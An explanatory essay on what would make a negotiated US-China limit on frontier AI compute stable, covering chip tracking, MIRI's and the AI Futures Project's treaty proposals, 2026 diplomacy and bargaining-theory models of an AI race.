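# What would make a negotiated limit on frontier AI compute stable

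## What would an agreement limit, and what would make it stable?

Compute is the computing power that companies and governments use to train, improve and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips housed in massive data centres (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2025). Engineers measure it by the number of chips, the arithmetic operations those chips perform, or the electrical power they draw.

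Most frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, comes from the United States and China. Each government worries about what the other might do with a decisive lead, and many researchers worry that a race for that lead will produce systems nobody can control. Some of them have proposed that the two states agree to limit the compute used for frontier AI and then bring the rest of the world into the agreement. No such agreement exists. Whether one would last depends on what it limits and what each side could expect without it.

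### Why compute

AI systems improve through more computation and better algorithms. Computation is easier to limit because it requires chips that have to be made, shipped, housed, powered and cooled, while an algorithm can cross a border in a conversation. Scott Alexander (2026) stresses in *Introducing Plan A* that few companies are involved in producing these chips. A few design them (Nvidia in the United States, Huawei in China) and a few can manufacture them (TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States, SMIC in China). Most finished chips go into enormous buildings that are hard to hide, and sales records can be used to trace many of the others.

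The count would miss some chips. Alexander reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about AI, that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same group's plan, say about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Both figures come from a group that wants a deal, so a sceptical intelligence service would want to make its own estimates.

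A limit on compute matters only if AI capability depends substantially on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete, a measure tracked by the research organisation METR. Both that length and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, this implies that the two grow in proportion, so slower growth in compute would mean slower progress. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, and that AI systems cannot set off a runaway by repeatedly improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Readers who expect such a runaway have reason to put less faith in a compute limit.

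Governments could cap the number of chips per country or per building, usually counted in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip. They could also cap the total number of operations (FLOP) used in a training run, the long calculation that turns data into a model. That total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds the run lasts. Or they could restrict what a data centre does, for instance by letting it run existing models for customers (inference) but not train new ones.

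A cap on the stock of chips is the easiest limit to inspect, because an inspector only has to find and count them, but it also takes computing power away from users who pose no threat. Caps on training runs and rules on use affect those users less, but they require someone to know what is happening inside the data center.

### Two proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the stricter of the two leading proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published it in November 2025. It proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs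 between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would forbid training a similar model again, though people could keep using existing models.

The draft also bans any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in roughly two weeks, but would need some four years to reach the outright ban at 10²⁴.

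Better algorithms would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, what now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², and the same sixteen chips could complete them in under two months. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work.

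The United States and China would lead the arrangement through an executive council, but they would need other countries to join. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, by one estimate. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

The AI Futures Project released the other proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story, which the project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), an unofficial digest, each country declares its compute, and the whole world stops new training runs while negotiators work out the rest. Training then resumes on condition that frontier companies disclose their algorithms. Alexander adds that a ceiling on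 capability rises at the same time and rate in both countries.

Davidson (2026), in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, estimates that compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. After the initial pause, the plan restricts software. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A rival can watch a data centre being built and destroy it if necessary, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it is known. The plan therefore lets each side audit the other's data centres and places new ones within reach of the rival's forces.

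One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement likes the general idea but would reverse this choice. The commenter would sharply restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance at whatever slower pace results, which they estimate would gain perhaps 15 to 30 years. MIRI would restrict both chips and algorithmic progress.

How much hidden compute a deal can tolerate also depends on how long the deal must last. If a country owns a million H100-equivalents, the 1.5% that inspectors might miss is 15,000 chips, over nine hundred times what MIRI's draft allows in any one unmonitored place. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a covert project with that many chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That risk is tolerable under a plan scheduled to finish by about 2040, but much less so under a halt that might have to last for decades.

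### Where the diplomacy stands

Neither proposal appears to be under negotiation. A news search in late November 2026 found no reports of talks between the United States and China on limiting compute.

What the two governments have is narrower. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had put export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment outside the proposed talks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the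 White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

Unofficial contacts go back further. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019.

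Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The understanding appears in no written statement from the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

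Policy on compute itself is moving the other way. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that such rented capacity makes up roughly a fifth of China's compute, though it doubts that the department will enforce the rule. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. The Straits Times reports in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that China has taken none so far, and that on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. The presidents are due to meet again in December.

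The United States already limits Chinese compute unilaterally, and China resents it. Negotiators of any treaty would have to decide what happens to the export controls, a subject Greer reportedly set aside. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that he expects the dialogue to work best on incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state groups. He thinks wider cooperation will stay difficult because AI safety is so closely tied to the contest over chips and computing power. Trump told his audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

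### Three tests of stability

No court or police force enforces a treaty between great powers. Such a treaty is stable if each party complies out of its own interest, and that interest can fail in three ways.

The first test is participation. Each side must prefer joining and staying in the agreement to a race, in which there is no agreement and each side develops frontier AI as fast as it chooses. A side's race payoff is what it expects to gain from the race, minus the costs and the risk of catastrophe. The second test is compliance. Even a government that is glad to have the treaty may do better by cheating while its rival stays bound, so each side must also prefer keeping the terms to secretly breaking them. The third test is whether participation and compliance continue to hold as circumstances change, such as when chips improve, leads widen or vanish, or leaders leave office.

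A deal can pass one test and fail another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the two sides could gain a total of 100 from AI if no catastrophe occurs. A race is worth 40 to country A, which is ahead, and 20 to country B. An agreement would give A 55 and B 45, so both should sign.

Suppose that a successful secret breakout, an advance beyond the agreed limit, is worth 90 to whichever side manages it, and that a failed one returns both sides to the race. If inspectors catch half of all attempts, cheating is worth 55 to B on average (half of 90 plus half of 20) and complying is worth 45, so B does better by cheating and the deal fails. Inspectors must catch about 64% of attempts to keep B honest and 70% to keep A honest.

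Suppose a treaty gives A 55 and B 45. Three years later A's lead has grown, and a race is now worth 60 to A and 5 to B. A will want to leave, because 60 is more than the 55 it gets under the treaty. But a race still yields only 65 in total, while an agreement yields 100, so a different split would leave both better off than a race. Whether the treaty survives depends on whether the parties can change its terms before one side leaves.

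The November understanding on military AI probably passes the participation test, because it requires little of either government. Compliance is less certain, because nobody has said how either side would check it. MIRI's draft does not yet pass even the participation test. By MIRI's own account, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence as of mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

Plan A gives China a stronger reason to agree to a limit than it gives the United States. Alexander argues that Beijing would gain from an enforced tie in a race it is losing. That argument gives the United States, which is ahead, no reason to accept a tie, and the scenario simply assumes that American leaders choose wisely. They would have to fear a catastrophe enough to give up some of their lead.

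Plan A is also vulnerable on the third test. In the story, countries ban a training practice when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", thinks it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this merely gives the well-informed a way to use force on one another. The objection is serious because, if clout decides the rules, every shift in power is a reason to reopen them.

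A stable agreement need not be a desirable one. Washington and Beijing might both accept a ceiling so high that someone builds a dangerous system without exceeding it, or terms that permanently shut every other country out of the industry. Either arrangement could pass all three tests. Conversely, MIRI's proposed halt may be what the world needs, if MIRI is right about the danger, and still collapse in its second year. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Those drawbacks make the agreement less desirable, but they threaten its stability only to the extent that participating governments object to them.

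How stable people expect an agreement to be can change which agreement they should want. The AI Futures Project takes seriously a much longer halt, which it calls Plan S, and says that people should favor it more the more they trust the deal to last and the less they expect more capable AI to help with safety. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the project's guess that even a well-run Plan S would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race.

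## How does bargaining theory treat a race as the alternative to a settlement?

The race payoffs of 40 and 20 in the example above were arbitrary. Bargaining theory offers a way to work out such figures. Political scientists developed it to explain war, and it applies to an AI race with some changes.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. War kills people and destroys property, so even a winner that gains more than it loses would have done better to get the same settlement without fighting. Saying that a war was worth it to one side therefore explains very little about why the two sides failed to agree first.

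His simplest example has two players dividing $100. Either can stop bargaining and start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Both players do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than $30, so player A's share can be anything between $30 and $70. That range is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of fighting.

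In the general version, the disputed thing is worth 1 and p is the probability that A wins a war. If they fight, A expects p minus its costs, and B expects 1 − p minus its costs. A will therefore accept any share above p minus A's costs, and B will let A have any share below p plus B's costs. The settlements between those two limits are the bargaining range. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so two states that care little about a piece of land have high costs of war over it even if few soldiers would die.

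He assumes that the states know there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. He also assumes that both states are risk-averse, so each would take half the prize for certain over a coin toss for all of it, and that the prize can be split as finely as the negotiators wish.

Why, then, do states fight? Fearon gives three explanations:

- **Private information.** Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reason to exaggerate. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each will demand at least $80 and no split can satisfy them.
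- **Commitment problems.** A deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them will later have reason to break it, and no authority can hold that side to its word. A state that is growing stronger, for instance, cannot easily promise not to demand more later.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Two princes cannot each have the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation the weakest, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. They can even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

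*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) instead models war as destroying a fraction d of the prize, so a war is worth p(1 − d) to A. This form suits an AI race better because the two sides mainly fear that the race will destroy what they are racing for.

### Putting a race in place of a war

Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 1 to the two sides together. If they race and no catastrophe occurs, A expects a share p of those benefits (its race share) and B expects the rest. With probability q the race ends in a catastrophe that destroys the benefits for everyone. Each side also bears a cost k, which covers things like duplicated effort, extra security and the hostility that a race brings. The race payoffs are:

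- for A, (1 − q)p − k
- for B, (1 − q)(1 − p) − k

Now suppose an agreement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A accepts if x is at least (1 − q)p − k. B accepts if 1 − x is at least (1 − q)(1 − p) − k, which means x can be at most 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p) + k. The difference between the upper and lower limits is the surplus, the amount the two sides together save by settling. It equals q + 2k, because the p terms cancel.

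Suppose A's race share is 0.75, the chance of catastrophe (q) is 0.2 and each side's cost (k) is 0.05. A race is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.55 to A and 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.15 to B. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.55, and B will accept any that gives A at most 0.85. The range between them is 0.30 wide, which equals q + 2k.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk from racing at 15%, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers. Using that figure would move the limits to about 0.59 and 0.84.

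Because p cancels, a bigger lead shifts the range without narrowing it, so a lopsided race is no reason in itself to think that a deal is impossible. A could also rationally accept 0.55 despite having a race share of 0.75. The race share counts only races that end well, and the leader has more to lose if the race ends badly. In the example, that danger lowers A's payoff by 0.15 and B's by only 0.05.

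The example so far assumes that a catastrophe leaves each side with nothing from AI but otherwise no worse off than today. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the cost of losing control of a superintelligent system can exceed the whole benefit of winning safely. Suppose each side already has something worth 1 to it, such as its population and cities, and a catastrophe would destroy that as well. Each side's payoff from racing then falls by a further 0.2, to 0.35 for A and −0.05 for B. B would now rather accept an agreement that gave it none of the benefits of AI than race.

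### If the agreement is dangerous or slow

The arithmetic above assumes that an agreement carries no risk of catastrophe and delivers all the benefits that a race could. A real agreement would carry some risk, because someone might cheat or a system under the limit might prove dangerous. A limit on compute would also delay some of the benefits by design.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how much risk comes from delaying AGI, which is roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which states have to guess at one another's capabilities and may miscalculate. If she is right, an agreement that prolongs this period carries some risk of war. Miles Brundage thinks the danger comes from speed, because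 competitors cut corners on safety and security. On his view a race has a high q, and the main reason for an agreement is to slow it down.

In the base example, a race is worth 0.70 to the two sides together (0.55 plus 0.15). An agreement has to be worth more than that, or no division of its value will satisfy both.

| Outcome | Worth to both sides together | Surplus over a race |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.70 | – |
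| Agreement with no risk and no delay | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Agreement with a 5% risk of catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with the same 20% risk as the race | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Agreement with a 5% risk, and delay that costs a fifth of the benefits | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Agreement with no risk, and delay that costs 35% of the benefits | 0.65 | none |

The comparison depends heavily on delay. Suppose governments value the benefits 3% less for each year they wait. A perfectly safe agreement that delayed the benefits by ten years would then be worth about 0.74, barely more than the race, and one that delayed them by twelve years would be worth less than the race. Plan A would delay them by ten years, and MIRI's halt could last for decades.

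The answer changes if governments also count what they would lose in a catastrophe. If each side already has something worth 1 that a catastrophe would destroy, a race is worth only 0.30 to the two together, and a safe agreement would be worth signing even if it meant a delay of almost forty years. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of future wealth will therefore find a long halt hard to justify, but those that take the chance of losing everything seriously may not.

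### Payoffs during talks and after they fail

Fearon calls war an "outside option", and in his model fighting ends the bargaining and settles the dispute for good. An AI race does not have to end the bargaining, because the United States and China are already competing, would keep competing while they negotiated, and could still sign an agreement after another two years of competition. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) accordingly models the contest as a series of interactions between the two countries.

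What a party receives during a dispute is therefore different from what it receives if it leaves for good, though the two are easy to confuse. A worker in a pay dispute, for example, could quit and take another job. The wage from that job sets the lowest offer she will accept, but she receives it only if she leaves. Strike pay reaches her only while the dispute lasts, and it affects how long she can afford to hold out for a better offer.

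In the AI case, the payoffs of 0.55 and 0.15 are what the sides get if talks fail for good, and they set the limits of the bargaining range. The payoff during talks depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose the race in the base example would take five years, with the same chance of catastrophe each year (about 4.4%) and a loss to each side of 0.01 a year. If the two sides sign today, they share 1. If they race for a year while they talk and then sign, they can expect to share about 0.94, which means the delay has used up roughly a fifth of the surplus.

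The loss may not fall evenly. In Powell's model, a state threatens war only if fighting is worth more to it than the status quo, and a state content with the status quo can let the talks drag on. Similarly, a government whose companies are pulling ahead during the talks may gain from stalling, even though the two sides together lose by it.

With a freeze on training during negotiations, as in Plan A, neither side could improve its position by dragging out the talks, at least through new training runs, and the danger would stop growing. If the talks failed, though, both sides would still go back to racing. A freeze would also put pressure on negotiators, because the government that found idle data centres more expensive would be in more of a hurry to sign. How these pressures affect the split is a separate question from whether a bargaining range exists.

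### Where a race is unlike a war

Much of the danger of an AI race comes from the development itself, and a state cannot escape that danger by declining to take part, whereas each side can avoid the harms of a war by staying out of it. *Information Hazards in AI Races* compares this danger to that of research on biological weapons, where an accidental release can harm people far beyond the countries doing the work.

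*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from this that the risk of catastrophe does not deter states from racing, however large the catastrophe would be. In the paper's model of an AI race, a state that waits suffers the same disaster as the state that goes ahead and fails, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice between them. In a nuclear first strike, by contrast, the expected damage does matter. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of disarming its enemy and will suffer retaliatory damage D if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of launching, the strike is worth trying only if the prize exceeds D, so doubling the damage doubles the prize needed to justify the strike.

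Bargaining theory gives more reason for hope, because a greater shared danger increases the surplus from a deal, even if it does nothing to make either side stop on its own. The less either side can reduce the danger by restraining itself, the more of the reduction has to come from an agreement.

Roussel and colleagues think individual restraint may have some use. In their model, a state that pauses runs its own programme with maximum safety, so pausing can lower the overall risk, and each side prefers to pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough. A country far ahead might slow down and still finish first, safely, but a pause by the laggard does little to reduce the danger from the leader. Their model includes a case where the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake it.

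The same model shows why a bargaining range is not enough. In one region, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a credible promise to cooperate if the other side does would solve it. In another region, racing is the only stable outcome, even when both governments can see that it will probably end badly. That region includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A bargaining range can exist there too, but it satisfies only the participation test. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also models compliance, with countries that join voluntarily and then pay to monitor one another for secret advances.

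The surplus of q + 2k counts only what A and B save, although a catastrophe would hit every country. If the rest of the world stands to lose as much as the two rivals combined, the total saving in the base example rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Third countries therefore have reason to support a deal with money, chip supplies or inspectors. They also have reason to worry about a deal that the two rivals consider safe enough for themselves. Leaders can also be shielded from the dangers they impose. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thinks such wars are very important in practice. Company executives and officials in an AI race might be in a similar position.

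### A race without a winner

In Fearon's model, whoever wins the war takes the whole prize. An AI race could end that way, but it could also end with both countries holding powerful systems, one somewhat better than the other. Roussel and colleagues represent this range of outcomes with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where coming first gives no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Toward the lower end, the loser still benefits from much of what the winner invents.

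This is why p has to mean an expected share of the benefits and not a chance of victory. A race share of 0.75 could be a 75% chance of getting everything or a guarantee of three quarters. A government that is indifferent to risk would value these equally, but a cautious one would prefer the guarantee. Suppose each side's satisfaction grows with the square root of what it receives, so that the first quarter of the benefits is worth as much to it as the other three. Suppose also that the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the race is winner-takes-all, then before costs A would settle for 0.36 and B for 0.04. If they were instead guaranteed three quarters and one quarter barring catastrophe, they would hold out for 0.48 and 0.16. Cautious governments therefore have the strongest reason to settle when the race is winner-takes-all.

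Estimates differ on how close to total a victory could be. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, AI governance researcher Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's 1995 article to superintelligence. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. One of his readers, who had also looked into the question, put the chance below 10%.

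In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a country can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. To disarm a nuclear-armed country, an attacker with AGI would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. A near-perfect missile shield would only encourage the other side to smuggle its bombs in.

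If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race between nuclear powers would keep its territory and government but might still lose markets, technological standing and influence over third countries. These stakes would be large but fairly easy to divide, which would help a negotiator. But his argument covers invasion and coercion much better than a catastrophe caused by the AI systems themselves, on which he says he has no considered view. It therefore bears on p and hardly at all on q.

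### A race that leads to war

A race, like war, is an alternative to a settlement, but it can also cause a war. A country that sees its rival approaching a decisive lead may attack while it still can. Delaney thinks this gives states a self-interested case for pre-emptive war, since nobody could hold the winner to promises it made before it won. For the same reason, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint in place of threats of preventive war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the lead does not have to be real. If leaders believe a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them, they may act on that belief regardless of Fearon's argument about submarines.

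If war is just another risk of racing, it makes racing worse for both sides and widens the range. For example, if a race that avoids catastrophe has a 10% chance of causing a war that destroys half the benefits, the lower limit falls from 0.55 to 0.52 and the upper limit rises from 0.85 to 0.86.

But if one side could choose to attack, it would compare the agreement with the better of racing and attacking. Suppose B, which is behind, could expect 0.25 from sabotaging A's data centres and only 0.15 from racing. B would then reject any agreement that gave it less than 0.25, and the most A could keep would fall from 0.85 to 0.75. A side that is behind in the race but good at sabotage can therefore demand more than its technology alone would justify.

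### Is control of superintelligence divisible?

Governments can share the benefits of AI through revenue, medicines, chip quotas or access to models, but control looks harder to share. If one superintelligent system could decide which of two governments has the last word, it is hard to see how either government could hold 70% of that authority.

There are partial answers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers proposed devices that would sit alongside AI chips and check, or even enforce, rules about what the chips compute. The paper uses them to explore several ways for states to keep a balance of power:

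- **Capping inputs.** States could limit the size of training runs or the total stock of chips. A cap on the stock would not need the new devices, only good tracking of the supply chain. But algorithms would go on improving, and a country with more chips could use them to improve its algorithms faster. A split of 70 to 30 in chips could grow into something much more lopsided in capability.
- **Sharing models.** The leader could hand over its best models to run on the other side's own hardware, in such a way that the recipient can use them privately and the leader cannot take them back.
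- **Mutual vetoes.** Each bloc could hold the power to switch off much of the other's AI compute. The laggard would gain leverage to slow the leader down or to demand a share of its technology.
- **A joint project.** All frontier development could move into one international organisation. Governments would then be dividing votes and access, though the paper concedes that this is a lot to ask of them politically.

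Suppose none of these works and only one country can control superintelligence. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. The two sides could draw lots. A lottery that gave A a 70% chance of sole control and B a 30% chance would be worth 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B, assuming that the winner could develop the system safely. Each side would expect more from this lottery than from the race.

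A lottery would work only if the loser accepted the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if neither can go to court afterwards. If B won the draw, A would have to let B go first despite having more chips, which would give A a strong reason to start building again. Governments may also refuse such a lottery from the outset. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War* that pride and ideology can rule out using a coin to settle a dispute.

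Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and superintelligence fits his argument well. Delaney argues that the losing side would find a rival's superintelligence acceptable, even attractive, if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone. That guarantee is missing, and it becomes harder to give once one side has a system that could make it immune to punishment. Control is easier to divide while it still consists of chips, electricity and access to data centres, which a state can withhold if the other side breaks its word.

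The paper on hardware guarantees also considers a much smaller concession than sharing control. The leader could keep most of its advantage and pledge never to develop anything that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. States have made this kind of pledge before, in a treaty that restricted missile defences. With advanced AI, though, inspectors would also have to look for weapons that nobody has thought of yet, which in the long run would mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

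## Must the agreed split match what a race would yield?

The agreed split does not have to match what a race would yield. In the base example, the race shares are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If the two sides agree on the odds, dividing the benefits of AI in those shares is enough to make both join, but any split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.85 would also leave both better off than racing.

### Why an exact match is enough

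Baliga and Sjöström prove that two countries can both do better by dividing a prize according to their chances of winning a war than by fighting over it. A country with a 75% chance of winning would get three quarters of the prize on average by fighting, but it would also suffer the losses of war. Taking three quarters peacefully gives it the same average share without those losses. The other country likewise does better by taking the remaining quarter peacefully.

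In an AI race, settling also removes the risk of catastrophe. Compared with racing, an agreement that gives A exactly p leaves A better off by qp + k and B better off by q(1 − p) + k. With a 20% risk of catastrophe and costs of 0.05 each, A gains 0.20 and B gains 0.10. Neither gain can be negative, so a split that matches p always lies inside the bargaining range.

This choice favors A, however. A gets two thirds of the surplus because it has more to lose in a catastrophe and so benefits more when the danger goes away. B could reasonably ask for a larger share.

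The proof also assumes that the agreement delivers the benefits without much delay. Suppose, as before, that governments value the benefits 3% less for each year they wait, and that a perfectly safe agreement delays them by eleven years. The agreement is then worth about 0.72 to the two sides together, slightly more than the 0.70 they expect from racing. But a three-quarters share would give A 0.54, and A can get 0.55 by racing. The two could still settle if A took about 78% of the total. An exact match is certain to work only if the agreement is worth at least as much as the race before subtracting each side's own costs, which is 0.80 here.

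The advantage of matching is that negotiators do not need to know how much each side fears a race. If A secretly thinks that a race would be safe and cheap, it will refuse 0.70 but still accept 0.75. Baliga and Sjöström credit Fey and Ramsay (2011) with the general version of this result. When two states know the balance of power, but not how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to their strength and both will accept. The method fails if each state has private information about the balance of power. In an AI negotiation, both governments would have to accept the same estimate of p, which may be the hardest thing to get.

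### Powell on benefits and power

Powell modeled the danger of war between states in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) and again in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). In his model, the danger is lowest when the states' current division of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power between them, and it grows as the gap widens. Political scientists have long argued about whether peace is more likely when power is evenly balanced or when one state dominates, but Powell found that neither is true in general.

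A state in this model is dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than it has now. When the division of benefits is close to the division of power, the cost of war keeps both states satisfied. When the two are far apart, one state is dissatisfied and demands a larger share. Its rival would usually rather concede something than fight, but doesn't know how much is enough and sometimes offers too little.

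Suppose B knows only that A's minimum share lies between 0.45 and 0.65, with every value equally likely. An agreement that gives A 0.65 is certain to satisfy it. At 0.60 there is a one in four chance that A would rather race, and at 0.50 the chance is three in four. B can offer more when A complains, but any offer below 0.65 carries some risk that A will race instead.

In Powell's model, small gaps do no harm, so the agreed split need not exactly match what a race would yield. His result is still a reason to avoid a split near the edge of the range. In the base example, an agreement that gave A 0.56 would pass the participation test, but A would leave if its lead grew slightly.

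The result needs some adjusting for AI. In Powell's model each state loses a fixed amount by fighting, so if both lose the same amount, the middle of the bargaining range is the probability of victory. The leader loses more in a catastrophe, which moves the middle towards equal shares. In the base example, the middle is 0.70, and a deal there leaves each side 0.15 better off than a race. A negotiator who wants the most room for error on both sides should therefore aim for a split somewhat closer to equal than the race share is.

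### Where in the range a deal might settle

The bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 gives the same figure by different reasoning. It picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. At 0.70, A and B each gain 0.15, and the product is 0.0225. At 0.75, A gains 0.20 and B gains 0.10, and the product falls to 0.020. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, such as that no other possible agreement would make both parties better off and that two parties in identical positions get identical shares.

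If both sides bear the same cost k, the Nash share for A is (1 − q)p + q/2. With no risk of catastrophe, A gets its race share of 0.75. With a 20% risk it gets 0.70, and with a 50% risk about 0.63. So the more dangerous both sides think a race would be, the more equal the split. A side that would suffer more from racing gets less. At a 20% risk, if B's cost were 0.15 and A's still 0.05, A's share would rise from 0.70 to 0.75.

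These figures assume that the two sides keep racing while they fail to agree. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that the product in Nash's solution should use each side's payoff during the deadlock, like the strike pay in the earlier example. The payoff from walking out only sets the minimum share a side will accept.

A freeze on AI development during the talks would therefore change the likely split. If the freeze hurt both sides equally and both were equally patient, they would divide the benefits evenly, except that A can get 0.55 by walking out. B would therefore have to offer A 0.55, but no more. By agreeing to a freeze, A would lower its expected share from 0.70 to 0.55. Plan A opens with a halt to new training runs, so American negotiators might want to settle the main terms before agreeing to the halt. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because existing models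 would keep running, mostly in American data centres.

A side could also try to force the outcome by committing itself first. With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, A could demand 0.85, or B could hold A to 0.55. Baliga and Sjöström model what happens when both sides try to commit, for instance by sending soldiers into disputed territory or announcing a claim they could not abandon without humiliation. If only one commitment succeeds, the other side backs down. If both succeed, their demands are incompatible and they fight, even though neither wanted to. If both sides try and each attempt has an even chance of success, they go to war a quarter of the time.

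In their model, making war more harmful makes it more likely, because a country that fears war more will concede more, which gives its rival more to gain from a bold claim. So although a greater shared danger widens the range of deals both sides could accept, it also gives each side more reason to grab the best position within that range. An American president who had promised Congress a permanent tenfold lead and a Chinese leader who had promised his party parity could both find it very hard to back down.

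Convention may decide the split when calculation leaves a range of acceptable ones. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when many agreements would do, people tend to converge on a focal point, an option that stands out, such as an even split, a round number or an old precedent. Naval negotiators in the 1920s settled on simple ratios. In the base example, ratios of two to one and three to one both fall inside the range, but equal shares do not, because A would get 0.50 and wants at least 0.55. A would accept equal shares only if the risk of catastrophe were about 27% or higher.

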